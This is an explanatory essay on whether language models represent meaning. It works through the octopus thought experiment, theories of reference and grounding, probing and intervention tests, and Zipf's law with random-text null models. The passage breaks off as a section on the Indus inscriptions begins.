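# What evidence can show that a language model represents meaning

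## What it would mean for a model to represent meaning

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers build one by training a large neural network on a large amount of text, and it can then answer questions, translate and hold a conversation. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a program represents what its words mean or only reproduces the patterns in which people use them. Their dispute continues an older search for measurable signs of meaning, in which scholars counted words in texts, symbols in undeciphered inscriptions and sounds in animal calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, in which about half of the researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

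Some of that disagreement is about the models, but much of it is about the word "meaning". No experiment can settle the second part until someone specifies which kind of meaning it is supposed to detect.

### Tokens, predictions and activations

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then estimates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next, given all the tokens before it. This probability is written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). If the text is "Maria put the keys in the drawer. Later she moved them to the bag. The keys are now in the", then "bag" might get most of the probability, "drawer" a little and "elephant" almost none.

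During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and changes the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over up to trillions of words. Nobody tells the network what a key is. To write text, the program picks a probable next token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again.

The network processes text in layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers that is at first the same wherever the token occurs. At every layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from other tokens, drawing more from the relevant ones, so the vector for "them" can take in information from "keys". The numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given text are its activations. Because the weights are fixed once training ends and only the activations change with each text, if a model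 keeps any record of where Maria's keys are, it is in the activations.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe post-training, a further stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a chatbot by training it on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked. The training goal alone doesn't settle whether a model represents meaning, since quite different mechanisms could serve that goal equally well. Millière and Buckner also warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict tokens. The crudest way to predict is to count how often "dog" rather than "cat" follows "The best pet is a". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reject the deflationary view that language models do much the same on a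 vast scale.

### Form and three kinds of meaning

Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, is the best-known statement of the sceptical case. It defines form as whatever one can observe of language, such as ink, bytes, sounds or the hand movements of signing. It defines meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding means recovering i from e. A speaker might say "The keys are in the bag" to answer a question or to ask somebody to fetch the keys. The sentence's conventional meaning stays constant across such uses, and a listener combines it with guesses about the speaker to work out the intent. Communicative intent and conventional meaning both tie language to something outside it.

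Other writers use "meaning" more broadly, and it helps to distinguish three uses. Reference is the link between a word and a thing, as when a real Maria says "my keys" and refers to a particular set of keys. Role in inference is which statements follow from which. For example, whoever has the keys can open the door, and keys in the bag are not in the drawer. The state of the situation is what a text has established so far. After the first sentence of the story, the keys are in the drawer, and after the second, they are in the bag.

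One of these kinds of meaning can be present without another. Maria is fictional, so the word "keys" in her story refers to nothing real, but the keys still have a definite location in the story. Someone who has never seen a key can still work out what follows from losing one. Evidence that a model has one kind of meaning is therefore not automatically evidence that it has another. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) similarly treats whether a model understands language and whether that gives it an understanding of the world as separate questions that need different evidence.

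### The octopus

Bender and Koller argue that a system exposed only to form cannot learn meaning, and illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and after listening for a long time it predicts B's replies very accurately. It also notices which words appear in similar contexts. If the islanders had written about keys, O would have learned that "keys" often appears near "bag", "drawer" and "door", but it still could not tell a key from a spoon if it were shown both.

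Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O manages small talk, which only has to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A is satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that A has supplied the meaning herself, since people who produce English sentences usually mean something by them. Finally, a bear attacks, and A begs for a way to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. O would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words with objects.

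The story includes a prediction that a system that learns only form will eventually be found out, but later models have weakened that prediction. When Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and they retold the story with an octopus that the islanders might never catch. Better answers do not refute the story's claim about training data, which is that nothing on the cable pairs a word with a thing, however long O listens.

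Bender and Koller also give two stricter cases. In the first, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but without any inputs or outputs, and is then asked to run a program. In the second, a model is trained on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, and their point is that the training data lacks the information that would make them fair.

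They also grant exceptions. Public code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input, so a learner that can interpret them has partial access to what the code does. The argument also doesn't cover models trained on tasks with semantic relations built in, such as reading comprehension. It applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings. A present-day chatbot, which is also trained using human rankings, falls at least partly outside that description.

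### Replies to the octopus

One reply is that meaning is not mainly reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that people reason with "justice", which has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine", which cannot have one. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" does not depend on the stamps anyone has seen. If a country issued stamps made of clear glass, or stamps bigger than a house, people would still recognise them, because a stamp is roughly what one pays for and attaches to a letter so that the letter gets to its destination. On this theory, known as conceptual role, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. For example, the equation f = m·a does not quite define force, mass or acceleration, but it states how they are related, and people can mean something by "force" without being able to say what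 force ultimately is.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach relations between concepts because the people who wrote it had those concepts. Physicists can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them, and a learner might infer relations between concepts from sentences in the same way. Ordinary writing is full of connections between keys, locks, doors and being late for work. So the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but has other parts.

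Millière and Buckner list old difficulties with the theory. Piantadosi and Hill draw on the philosopher Ned Block's version, which requires conceptual roles to mediate between sensory input and behaviour, and a text model has neither in any straightforward sense. Statistical association may also only imitate inference. "Keys" can raise the probability of "door" even if nothing in the network treats having the keys as a reason to expect the door to open. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that indefinitely many webs of concepts are internally coherent, so something outside the web has to pick out the one that fits our world. Still, if meaning lies in how internal states relate to one another, researchers have to examine those states, because neither the training data nor the architecture can settle the issue.

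*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) keeps the focus on reference but disputes how words acquire it. Ants at a picnic might happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand just as a friend, Luke, texts the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, because Gödel proved the result. Yet all Luke knows of Peano is one mistaken sentence he has just read, and the only description he could give fits Gödel. His word refers to Peano because of its history, a chain of use in a community of speakers that goes back to Peano himself. This is externalism, a view due to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. In one of Putnam's examples, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to those who can.

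The words in a model's training text have histories of this sort. If Luke can pick up a name from a single line, perhaps a model can too, even if it has never touched a key, just as Luke never met Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this. They think it depends entirely on whether the model belongs to the speech community, and one obstacle is that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use a word as others use it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that even if reference needs little knowledge, it may still need intention, since someone can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing of its nature. Millière and Buckner report two responses. Koch proposes that a design that reproduces past usage can take the place of intention, and Pepp drops the requirement altogether.

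If this reply is right and a word's history gives it its reference, experimenters cannot find that reference by measuring the network's internals. There would also be some reason to say that a much simpler program given the same text inherits the same reference.

Coelho Mollo and Millière set a condition on the inside of the model. They start from Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. A learner who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up symbols but finds only more symbols, never the things they refer to. Language models compute with vectors, but they seem to face the same difficulty, called the "vector grounding problem". Researchers use "grounding" for links to the world, to sensory images, to other words, to a partner's understanding in conversation and to a store of facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only links to the world solve the problem. A camera does not solve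 it by itself, because it links vectors to more vectors.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an internal state refers to a thing if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and if evolution or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. Text meets the information condition secondhand, because people who handled keys wrote about them, just as most of us know about enriched uranium only from others. Selection is harder to show, since success in next-token prediction means matching text, whether or not the text is true. Their main answer is that post-training can make success depend on the facts. People rank answers for truthfulness, and training strengthens whatever produced the good ones. One might object that success then depends on the facts only through the raters, who reward what they believe to be true.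 When they restated the argument on the Brains Blog, after the final version of the paper appeared in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière added more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. For example, a network that predicts legal moves in a board game such as Othello may come to track the board because doing so improves its predictions.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that the link to the world is the relevant one but maintains that the problem remains unsolved. In a comment on the blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. This objection applies only partly, because Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that internal states can have content and expressly leave understanding aside. The table shows what each position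 would attribute to a text-trained model that has just processed the story of the keys.

| Position | Reference to real keys | Role of "keys" in inference | Where the keys are now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | No | Only similarity between words, a weak reflection of meaning | Coherent text at most, with no interpretation behind it |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Largely missing, and optional for meaning | Yes, in good part | Probably; they cite signs that models update a record of objects and situations |
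| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes for the words, if the model belongs to the speech community | Learnable in principle | Not discussed |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes after suitable post-training, perhaps sometimes before | Yes, but not enough for reference | Plausible in rule-bound domains such as board games |

### Carrying information, being usable, being used

Several of these positions depend on internal states that represent something, but researchers disagree about what makes a state a representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the conceptions of representation used in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels.

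On the most permissive view, a state represents anything it carries information about, meaning anything it statistically depends on. Heart rate, for example, would represent excitement. The octopus would meet this standard. Almost any network that has processed the story would also meet it and so represent the location of the keys, because its activations depend on the text and the text determines the location.

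A more demanding conception requires that the information serve the system's goals and be in a format the system could use. Signals leaving the retina contain information about the identity of the object in view, but the brain must process them much further before it can act on that information. To test for a usable format, researchers often train a probe, a small separate predictor that reads a chosen property from the activations. They keep the probe simple so that it cannot do extensive processing itself. If a probe can tell bag stories from drawer stories that it wasn't trained on, the location is decodable. Treating this as evidence of a usable format requires an assumption about what the rest of the network can read, and even if the network can read the information, it may never do so.

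The last conception requires actual use: the state must affect what the system does. A researcher can test this directly by shifting the activations from the pattern typical of "bag" to the pattern typical of "drawer", leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the model now continues with "drawer". Neuroscientists have comparable evidence for the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. Stimulating it electrically makes people see face-like forms, and damaging it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. Beckmann and Queloz describe a case in which researchers found an activation pattern specific to the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge.

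Baker and colleagues decline to rank the three conceptions, since each suits a different research project. But the permissive one is too easy to satisfy to distinguish the sides in the dispute over meaning. Even showing that a system uses an internal state can leave open what that state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that part of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the strike at prey, and they still argue over what it represents.

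### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

Philosophers ask for more than correlation because a representation must be able to be wrong. Millière and Buckner explain this with the example of a state in a frog's brain that responds to flies and occasionally to a bee. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee", so responding to a bee is not a mistake, and no other response could be one either. Baker and colleagues give a human example. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will reach left for a cup that is on the right, although the visual system carries just as much information about the cup as before, so a measure of information cannot detect the error.

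An activation that represents the keys as being in the drawer must be capable of being false, just as the sentence "The keys are in the drawer" is false when they are in the bag. A state might usually be active when a story puts the keys in the bag, but also become active when a story mentions a bag and the keys are elsewhere. It may represent the location of the keys and sometimes misrepresent it, or it may accurately register mentions of bags. On the second interpretation, the model relies on a surface regularity, a pattern in the symbols that a system can exploit without tracking what the symbols are about. Correlation cannot determine which interpretation is correct.

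On most theories, what a state represents depends on its function, meaning what training selected it to do, and departures from that function count as errors. Millière and Buckner describe a test that builds on this idea. They use grammatical number as their example, but the test also applies to the keys. When the model makes a mistake, such as continuing Maria's story with "drawer", researchers read the relevant activations with a probe. If the probe also gives "drawer", they push the activations towards "bag" and check whether the answer becomes correct. If it does, that is some evidence, which Millière and Buckner call defeasible, that the model went wrong because an internal state misrepresented the situation. The test also requires a theory of function, because an intervention can show that a state matters without showing what it is supposed to represent.

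### How much a sign is worth

Suppose that a model finishes Maria's story with "bag". What that shows depends on how often a model that tracks the keys would give this answer, and equally on how often a model that tracks nothing would. The comparison is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(finding | hypothesis true) ÷ P(finding | hypothesis false)

The odds one should give the hypothesis after seeing the evidence are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

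In this invented example, a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a model tracks the locations of objects. She gives it twenty stories like Maria's, and in all of them the keys end up in the last place mentioned. A model that tracks the keys would pass with probability 0.95. A trivial program that repeats the last place named would pass with probability 0.90, allowing for occasional errors. A pass is therefore about 1.06 times as likely from a model that tracks the keys as from the trivial program (0.95 ÷ 0.90), so a pass raises her estimate from 20 per cent to 21.

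She then rewrites the stories so that another place comes last: "Maria moved the keys from the drawer to the bag and shut the drawer." These stories are harder, and a model that tracks the keys passes with probability 0.80. The trivial program now passes with probability 0.04. From the same starting odds, a pass multiplies the odds that the model tracks the keys by 20, to 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 83 per cent. A fail would lower that probability to about 5 per cent.

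The program that repeats the last place is a null model, a system that certainly lacks the property being tested and that the researcher measures in the same way. The right null model depends on the kind of meaning being tested. This one helps test whether a model follows the situation, but not whether "keys" refers to anything. The bottom half of the ratio also covers every way of lacking the property, and this program is only one of them. A program that names whatever place follows the word "to" would pass the harder stories too, so the figure of 20 is too high until somebody tries that program. A sign that appears almost as often without meaning as with it provides almost no evidence of meaning. One of the oldest proposed signs, a regular pattern in how often words occur, also appears in the output of random typing.

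## Zipf's law and texts typed at random

Zipf's law is a rule about how often the different words of a text occur. To check it, one counts every word in a long text and lists the words from the most frequent to the least. A word's place in the list is its rank, r. The law states that the word at rank r has a frequency f(r) of roughly

f(r) ∝ 1 / r^α, with α close to 1.

If α is exactly 1, the second word on the list occurs half as often as the first, and the hundredth occurs a hundredth as often. On a graph of frequency against rank with logarithmic axes, the points lie near a straight line with slope −α. The American linguist George Kingsley Zipf made the pattern famous in the 1930s and 1940s, but it was known earlier. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) traces it to work that Estoup published in 1916.

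The first two counts in the table come from *Who's afraid of George Kingsley Zipf?*, and the other two come from Zanette's *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2012). The last column gives the count for "the" divided by the rank.

| Text | Word | Rank | Count | Predicted by 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A collection of English | the | 1 | almost 70,000 | – |
| A collection of English | of | 2 | just over 36,000 | about 35,000 |
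| *David Copperfield* | the | 1 | 13,763 | – |
| *David Copperfield* | retheguidingstarofmyexistence | 14,078 | 1 | 0.98 |

The long word is a phrase that Dickens printed without spaces. It occurs once, so it ties for last among the novel's 14,078 different words. The formula fits both ends of this list well, but fits the middle less well. If every word followed 1/r exactly, starting from 13,763 for "the", the novel would be about 139,000 words long, but it has 363,128. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot improved the fit by adding a constant to the rank, f(r) ∝ 1/(r + β)^α, with β around 2.7. *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (Piantadosi, 2014) treats this version as the current form of the law.

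Even the better versions of the law are approximations. Williams, Lessard and colleagues (2014), in *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words*, found that the law holds for single words over at most three or four orders of magnitude. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tested three versions on more than 30,000 books, and the best one fitted just over 40 per cent of them.

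### Least effort

Zipf derived the law from a compromise between the efforts of speakers and listeners. Speakers would work least if a few words served for everything, while listeners would work least if every meaning had its own word. He also noticed that frequent words tend to be short, which saves speakers effort. If he was right, the law is a by-product of people trying to make themselves understood, and finding it in an unknown text would be some evidence that whoever wrote the text meant something by it.

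Ferrer i Cancho and Solé turned the idea into a mathematical model in 2003. The model has a table of which words can refer to which meanings. The speaker's effort grows with the variety of words, and the listener's effort grows with uncertainty about what a word refers to. One parameter, λ, sets the balance between the two. Zipf's law appears when λ is about 0.41 but not when it is 0.3 or 0.5. Piantadosi objects that a mechanism that works only at one finely chosen value is fragile, and that the model assumes people need to express every meaning equally often.

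### The monkey at the typewriter

Mandelbrot in 1953, the psychologist George Miller in 1957 and Wentian Li in 1992 showed that a process with no speaker and no listener gives nearly the same curve. In Miller's version, a monkey hits letter keys and the space bar at random, and any string between two spaces counts as a word. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, print a sample of random text that begins "wbqcrw h q rorjleabeyxkrlpqkpchnesguliwkb mrltn q a rss".

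The derivation takes three steps. Suppose the keyboard has M equally likely letters and the monkey hits the space bar with probability s. Any particular letter then has probability (1 − s)/M. To type one particular word of L letters, such as "key" with L = 3, the monkey has to hit L particular letters in a row and then a space, so

P(word of length L) ∝ ((1 − s)/M)^L.

Longer words are always rarer, so a ranking by frequency puts all the one-letter words first, then all the two-letter words, and so on. There are M + M² + … + M^L words of up to L letters, and the last term dominates the sum. A word of length L therefore has a rank r of about M^L, so L ≈ ln r / ln M.

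Putting this value of L into the first formula gives

f(r) ∝ ((1 − s)/M)^(ln r / ln M) = r^(−α), where α = 1 − ln(1 − s)/ln M.

For 26 letters and a space probability of 0.18, ln(1 − s) is −0.198 and ln M is 3.258, so α is about 1.06. This value is well within the range found in real texts. The next table shows where it comes from.

| Letters in the word | Possible words | Ranks | Expected count of each in a million words |
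|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 1–26 | 6,923 |
| 2 | 676 | 27–702 | 218 |
| 3 | 17,576 | 703–18,278 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 456,976 | 18,279–475,254 | 0.22 |

Each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and makes each word about 32 times rarer. Because 26 and 32 are close, frequency falls only slightly faster than rank rises, so the exponent is slightly above 1. In Li's case, the space bar is as likely as any single letter, and the exponent is ln(M + 1)/ln M for an alphabet of M letters, or 1.01 for 26 letters.

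The table also shows that the curve falls in steps, since all words of the same length are equally likely. Unequal letter probabilities smooth out the steps. Berman (2025), in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, adds a "critical length", the word length at which the monkey can expect to type a given word once. In a text of a million words, it lies between three and four letters. Shorter words recur, and most of the longer words that appear do so only once. Random typing can thus produce a small core of common words and a long tail of rare ones without any grammar or subject matter.

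*Miller's monkey updated* (Caplan, Kodner and Yang, 2020) quotes Miller's conclusion that one can obtain the law "without appeal to least effort, least cost, maximal information". Piantadosi offers a demonstration with real English, splitting a large body of text at every "e" instead of every space. "I ate a enchilada for easter" then yields "words" such as "nchilada for" and "ast". Nobody uses these units to mean anything, but they too fall near a straight line.

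Meaningless processes other than random typing can also produce Zipf's law. In the 1950s Herbert Simon described one that writes a text one whole word at a time. It sometimes adds a new word and otherwise repeats an old one, favouring words it has already used often. The resulting text follows the law or comes close to it. Researchers have found similar curves in music and in the instructions that computer programs send to hardware.

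### A shuffled book

An even simpler null model is a real book with its words in random order. If somebody shuffled the words of *David Copperfield*, "the" would still occur 13,763 times and every other word count would stay the same. Anything calculated from those counts would also stay the same, including the exponent and the quality of the fit. Zipf's law therefore can't distinguish the novel from its shuffled copy (the likelihood ratio is exactly 1). Word counts also can't distinguish "The keys are in the bag, not in the drawer" from "The keys are in the drawer, not in the bag", although the keys are in different places.

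Dickens chose the words in the shuffled copy to tell a story, so a frequency table might still be evidence of where the words came from, even though it contains no information about what any sentence conveys. This would require tables from meaningful writing to differ from tables from random typing.

### Real books against typed ones

Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg argue that real texts do differ from randomly typed ones, and complain that defenders of the random-typing explanation rarely plotted the two on the same graph. The usual derivations give a frequency for words of a certain length, or for their average rank, whereas Zipf's law applies to every individual rank. They also assume an extremely long text.

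Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg took ten English texts, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (27,342 words) to *Ulysses* (269,589 words), and generated many random texts with the same number of words as each. In one version, all characters were equally likely. In another, the letters were equally likely but the space had the same frequency as in the book. In the most realistic version, each character could have its own probability, and one setting copied these probabilities from the book. They then compared the real and random texts by the number of different words, the average rank of the words, and the spread of the ranks.

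The smallest gap between a book and a random text was 36.8 standard deviations, for *A Christmas Carol* and a text typed at random with only four letters of unequal probability. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the distribution, chance produces a gap that large at most once in about 1,350 tries. When the random text used the book's own letter frequencies, every gap was at least 85 standard deviations. Every book had fewer different words than its random counterpart. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg suggest that this is because writers take words from a stock they already know, while random typing forms each word from scratch.

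Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg's test could not cover every possible keyboard. A gap in standard deviations also grows with the length of the text, so it measures how certain a difference is, not how large. Any simple model is more likely to fail on a long text, and more than half of the books that Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues examined did not fit even the most successful version of Zipf's law. But a novel can still be told from random typing by graphing the whole distribution instead of comparing only the slope, because the typed texts show steps and plateaus that the books lack.

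### Frequency follows meaning

Piantadosi argues against random typing in a different way. He first corrects a common error in graphs of word frequency against rank. Researchers usually take a word's rank and its frequency from the same count, which creates a downward slope even where none exists. If all words were equally likely, some would still occur more often by chance and take the top ranks. Piantadosi therefore divides the occurrences of each word at random into two groups, and uses one to find the rank and the other to find the frequency. In a large collection of American English, the Mandelbrot formula still fits well after this correction, but the deviations from it rise and fall systematically, even among the 25 most frequent words.

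Some of what the formula leaves out is related to meaning. Calude and Pagel compared basic words such as "mother" across 17 languages from six families. On average, the frequencies of these words in one language accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in the frequencies of their equivalents in another (on a logarithmic scale). Number words are even more regular in English, Russian and Italian, where their frequency falls roughly with the square of the number, so "two" is about four times as common as "four". In the monkey's text, a word's frequency depends only on its letters, so the number it stands for would make no difference.

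Other results in the same review complicate this picture, because they show the pattern both when words differ in meaning and when they hardly do. Piantadosi asked 25 people to continue a story about eight aliens with invented names, such as Wug and Plit. The instructions didn't make any alien more important than another, but across all the stories the frequencies of the eight names were close to Zipf's law. Taboo words that all refer to the same thing follow a similar curve. So do the names of the planets, where nature, not the language, determines what there is to name.

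Piantadosi finds no existing theory that explains all of these facts. *Unzipping Zipf's law* (Lestrade, 2017) later proposes an explanation that combines grammar and meaning. Grammar divides words into classes of very different sizes, and a word's meaning has to be specific enough to be useful and general enough to be reused. In Lestrade's computer model, neither grammar nor meaning produces the law by itself. If the law arises this way in human language, meaning is one of its causes, but the law would still be poor evidence of meaning because other causes also produce it.

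### An explanation and a null model

The critics of random typing are right that it does not explain human language. The psychologist Davis Howes objected in 1968 that Miller's argument would be perfect for text typed by monkeys, but that people do not produce words by accidentally hitting the space bar. They know whole words and choose them to say something.

Howes's objection does not show that Zipf's law indicates meaning. A null model has to produce text that lacks meaning but still follows the law, as the monkey does, even if it doesn't describe how people write. The objection also doesn't apply to the other null models, since Simon's process works with whole words and a shuffled book consists of words that a person chose.

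The evidence that meaning affects frequency does not help either, because it consists of matches between frequencies and meanings that researchers already knew. Calude and Pagel needed lists of translations to compare frequencies across languages, and people can see the pattern in number words only if they know which word stands for which number. Neither finding depends on the straight line on the graph. Researchers have found near-Zipfian frequencies in Meroitic, an extinct language that nobody has managed to translate, but they have not learned from this what any sentence means.

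### Why frequent words are short

A dispute about word length raises the same problem. In 2011 Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson argued that languages are more efficient than Zipf thought. On their account, a word's length should depend on how much information it usually conveys, meaning how hard it is to predict in context, and not just on how often it occurs. In 10 of the 11 languages they studied, information predicted length better than frequency did.

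Ferrer-i-Cancho, this time supporting the random-typing account, replied with Moscoso del Prado Martín that word length also increases linearly with information in random typing. Each additional letter makes a typed word less probable by a constant factor, so its information, the negative logarithm of its probability, rises by a constant amount.

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2018), in *Information content versus word length in natural language*, reply that their main result was that information predicts word length better than frequency does, not the straight line. In a randomly typed text, context makes no difference, so the two quantities are the same and neither can predict better. They also cite an experiment by Mahowald and colleagues in which people choosing between pairs such as "chimp" and "chimpanzee" preferred the short form when the sentence made the word easy to predict. This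 is a good reply because it identifies a measurement that must differ between the null model and real language.

Caplan and colleagues responded to a different paper by the same group, from 2012, which had found that ambiguous words tend to be short, frequent and easy to pronounce. The group took this as another mark of efficient communication, since listeners can work out from context which "bank" a speaker means. Caplan and colleagues refined the random-typing monkey so that it makes pronounceable words. It produces sounds one at a time, and the probability of each sound depends on the two before it, as in English, Dutch or German. The program then assigns additional meanings at random, with forms the monkey has produced more often being more likely to receive them. The resulting vocabularies showed every significant correlation that the 2012 paper had reported.

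They then started a more elaborate monkey model with the English vocabulary of 1900 and used it to generate words for the twentieth century. A new meaning uses an existing word's form if the two meanings are close enough, and otherwise gets a newly generated form. The model's new words averaged 5.86 sounds, against 7.23 for the words that English speakers really added, so by this measure the model was more efficient than the speakers, even though it has no speakers in it.

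The improved monkey shows that short, ambiguous words are weak evidence of pressure to communicate well. It is less relevant to the 2011 result because it produces no sentences in which a word could be more or less predictable. It is also a less neutral null model than Miller's because its sound patterns come from real vocabularies. Those patterns may carry traces of whatever shaped the vocabularies, including any pressure for efficiency.

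### Zipf's law in text written by language models

Berman's November 2025 paper on random text applies the old argument to language models. Berman warns that Zipf-like curves in a model's output are a baseline, not a sign of competence, because independent random characters also produce them. Berman suggests testing whether models can distinguish real language from random strings with similar frequency curves.

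The paper contains mathematics and argument but no measurements of model output, and typing at random is a poor description of how a language model produces text. In the paper's random text, for example, all words of the same length are equally likely, and long runs of a single letter appear. A simpler reason to expect a language model's output to follow Zipf's law is that the model learns to imitate its training text, which follows the law. If the model gets word frequencies about right, its output will follow the law too.

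Part of the pattern also comes from the tokens themselves, and is in the data before a network has learned anything. Berman and Stapleton (a different Berman) studied byte-pair encoding, a common method of building a model's vocabulary. It starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, merges it into a new token and repeats. With more merges, token frequencies came closer to Zipf's law. Berman and Stapleton also trained small language models on the tokenized text, and the uncertainty in the models' predictions moved towards the value they had calculated from the law.

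The most detailed recent measurements of words in finished text come from *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rewrite eight collections of human documents without changing what the documents said. A ninth collection, HC3, contains answers by people and by ChatGPT to the same questions. For each collection, they fitted one exponent to the 2,000 most frequent words and another to the rest. The table shows the results for four of the nine collections.

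| Collection | People, frequent words | Model, frequent words | People, rarer words | Model, rarer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE (forum posts) | 1.064 | 0.952 | 1.648 | 1.851 |
| MS MARCO (web pages) | 0.887 | 0.845 | 1.653 | 1.772 |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 0.885 | 0.887 | 1.727 | 1.793 |
| HC3 (ChatGPT's answers) | 1.022 | 1.014 | 1.700 | 1.789 |

The models' text follows the law about as well as the human text does, with small but consistent differences. The models used common words more evenly in eight of the nine collections, and their word frequencies fell off faster among rare words in all nine. For example, they wrote "significant" where people had written "important", and they used fewer specialised terms. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on three collections with more and less random word choice, and with Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found much the same pattern.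 All three models they ran themselves have only seven or eight billion parameters, so the exact exponents may not hold for the far more capable systems of late 2026.

Huang and colleagues suspect that training on human rankings makes models write more for the reader's convenience, which would flatten the curve for common words. This is a guess because they did not measure the same models before that training.

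These exponents may help show whether a person or a program wrote a text, but they give odd results as a measure of meaning. If an exponent closer to 1 meant more meaning, the models' texts would have more meaning than the human texts in four of the nine collections. One of these is HC3, where the exponent is 1.014 for ChatGPT's answers and 1.022 for the human answers.

### Measures that depend on word order

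A book and its shuffled copy have the same word counts, so telling them apart requires measuring something that shuffling destroys. Zanette illustrates this with *David Copperfield*, in which about a sixth of the words are nouns. If we assume for simplicity that a noun always follows "the", shuffling the book would reduce the chance of finding a noun there from 100 per cent to about 17 per cent. Another measure is how much a text shrinks when compressed. Compression programs look for repeated sequences, and a shuffled text has fewer of them, so it shrinks less.

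Deng, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Two halves of a meaningful text are statistically different*, wanted a test that would work even on an unknown writing system. They split 156 novels of 10,000 to 50,000 words and 350 other texts on varied topics in the middle, then compared the halves, which share an author, style and subject. In most texts, the first half had more different words and more words that occur only once or twice, and it was harder to compress. These differences disappeared when they shuffled the words before splitting the text. Texts were also easier to compress in their normal word order than in reverse.

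Deng and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because a story has to introduce its people, places and conflicts before it can resolve them. They studied only texts with a single line of narrative, leaving out poems, letters, biographies and collections of stories. The result is a tendency across hundreds of texts, so we can infer little from it about any one document.

Passing such a test rules out a shuffled text, but other meaningless texts would pass too. A program that chose each word according to which words followed the previous one in Dickens would put plenty of nouns after "the" without keeping track of the characters. Deng and colleagues note that correlations between distant parts of a text, which some researchers have proposed as a sign of meaning, also occur in dictionaries, which have meaningful entries but no overall message. An equally simple program would pass their own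 test. It could draw words at random from a list and remove a third of them from the list halfway through. Its output would also have more different words in the first half than in the second, and shuffling would remove the difference.

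## The Indus inscriptions and humpback whale song

Between about 2600 and 1900 BCE, people of the Indus civilization, in what is now Pakistan and north-western India, put short rows of signs on seals, tablets, pottery and tools. Archaeologists have found about 4,000 of these inscriptions, which nobody has deciphered. They average five signs, and the longest on a single surface has 17. Most scholars thought the signs were writing until 2004, when Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that they were religious or political emblems.

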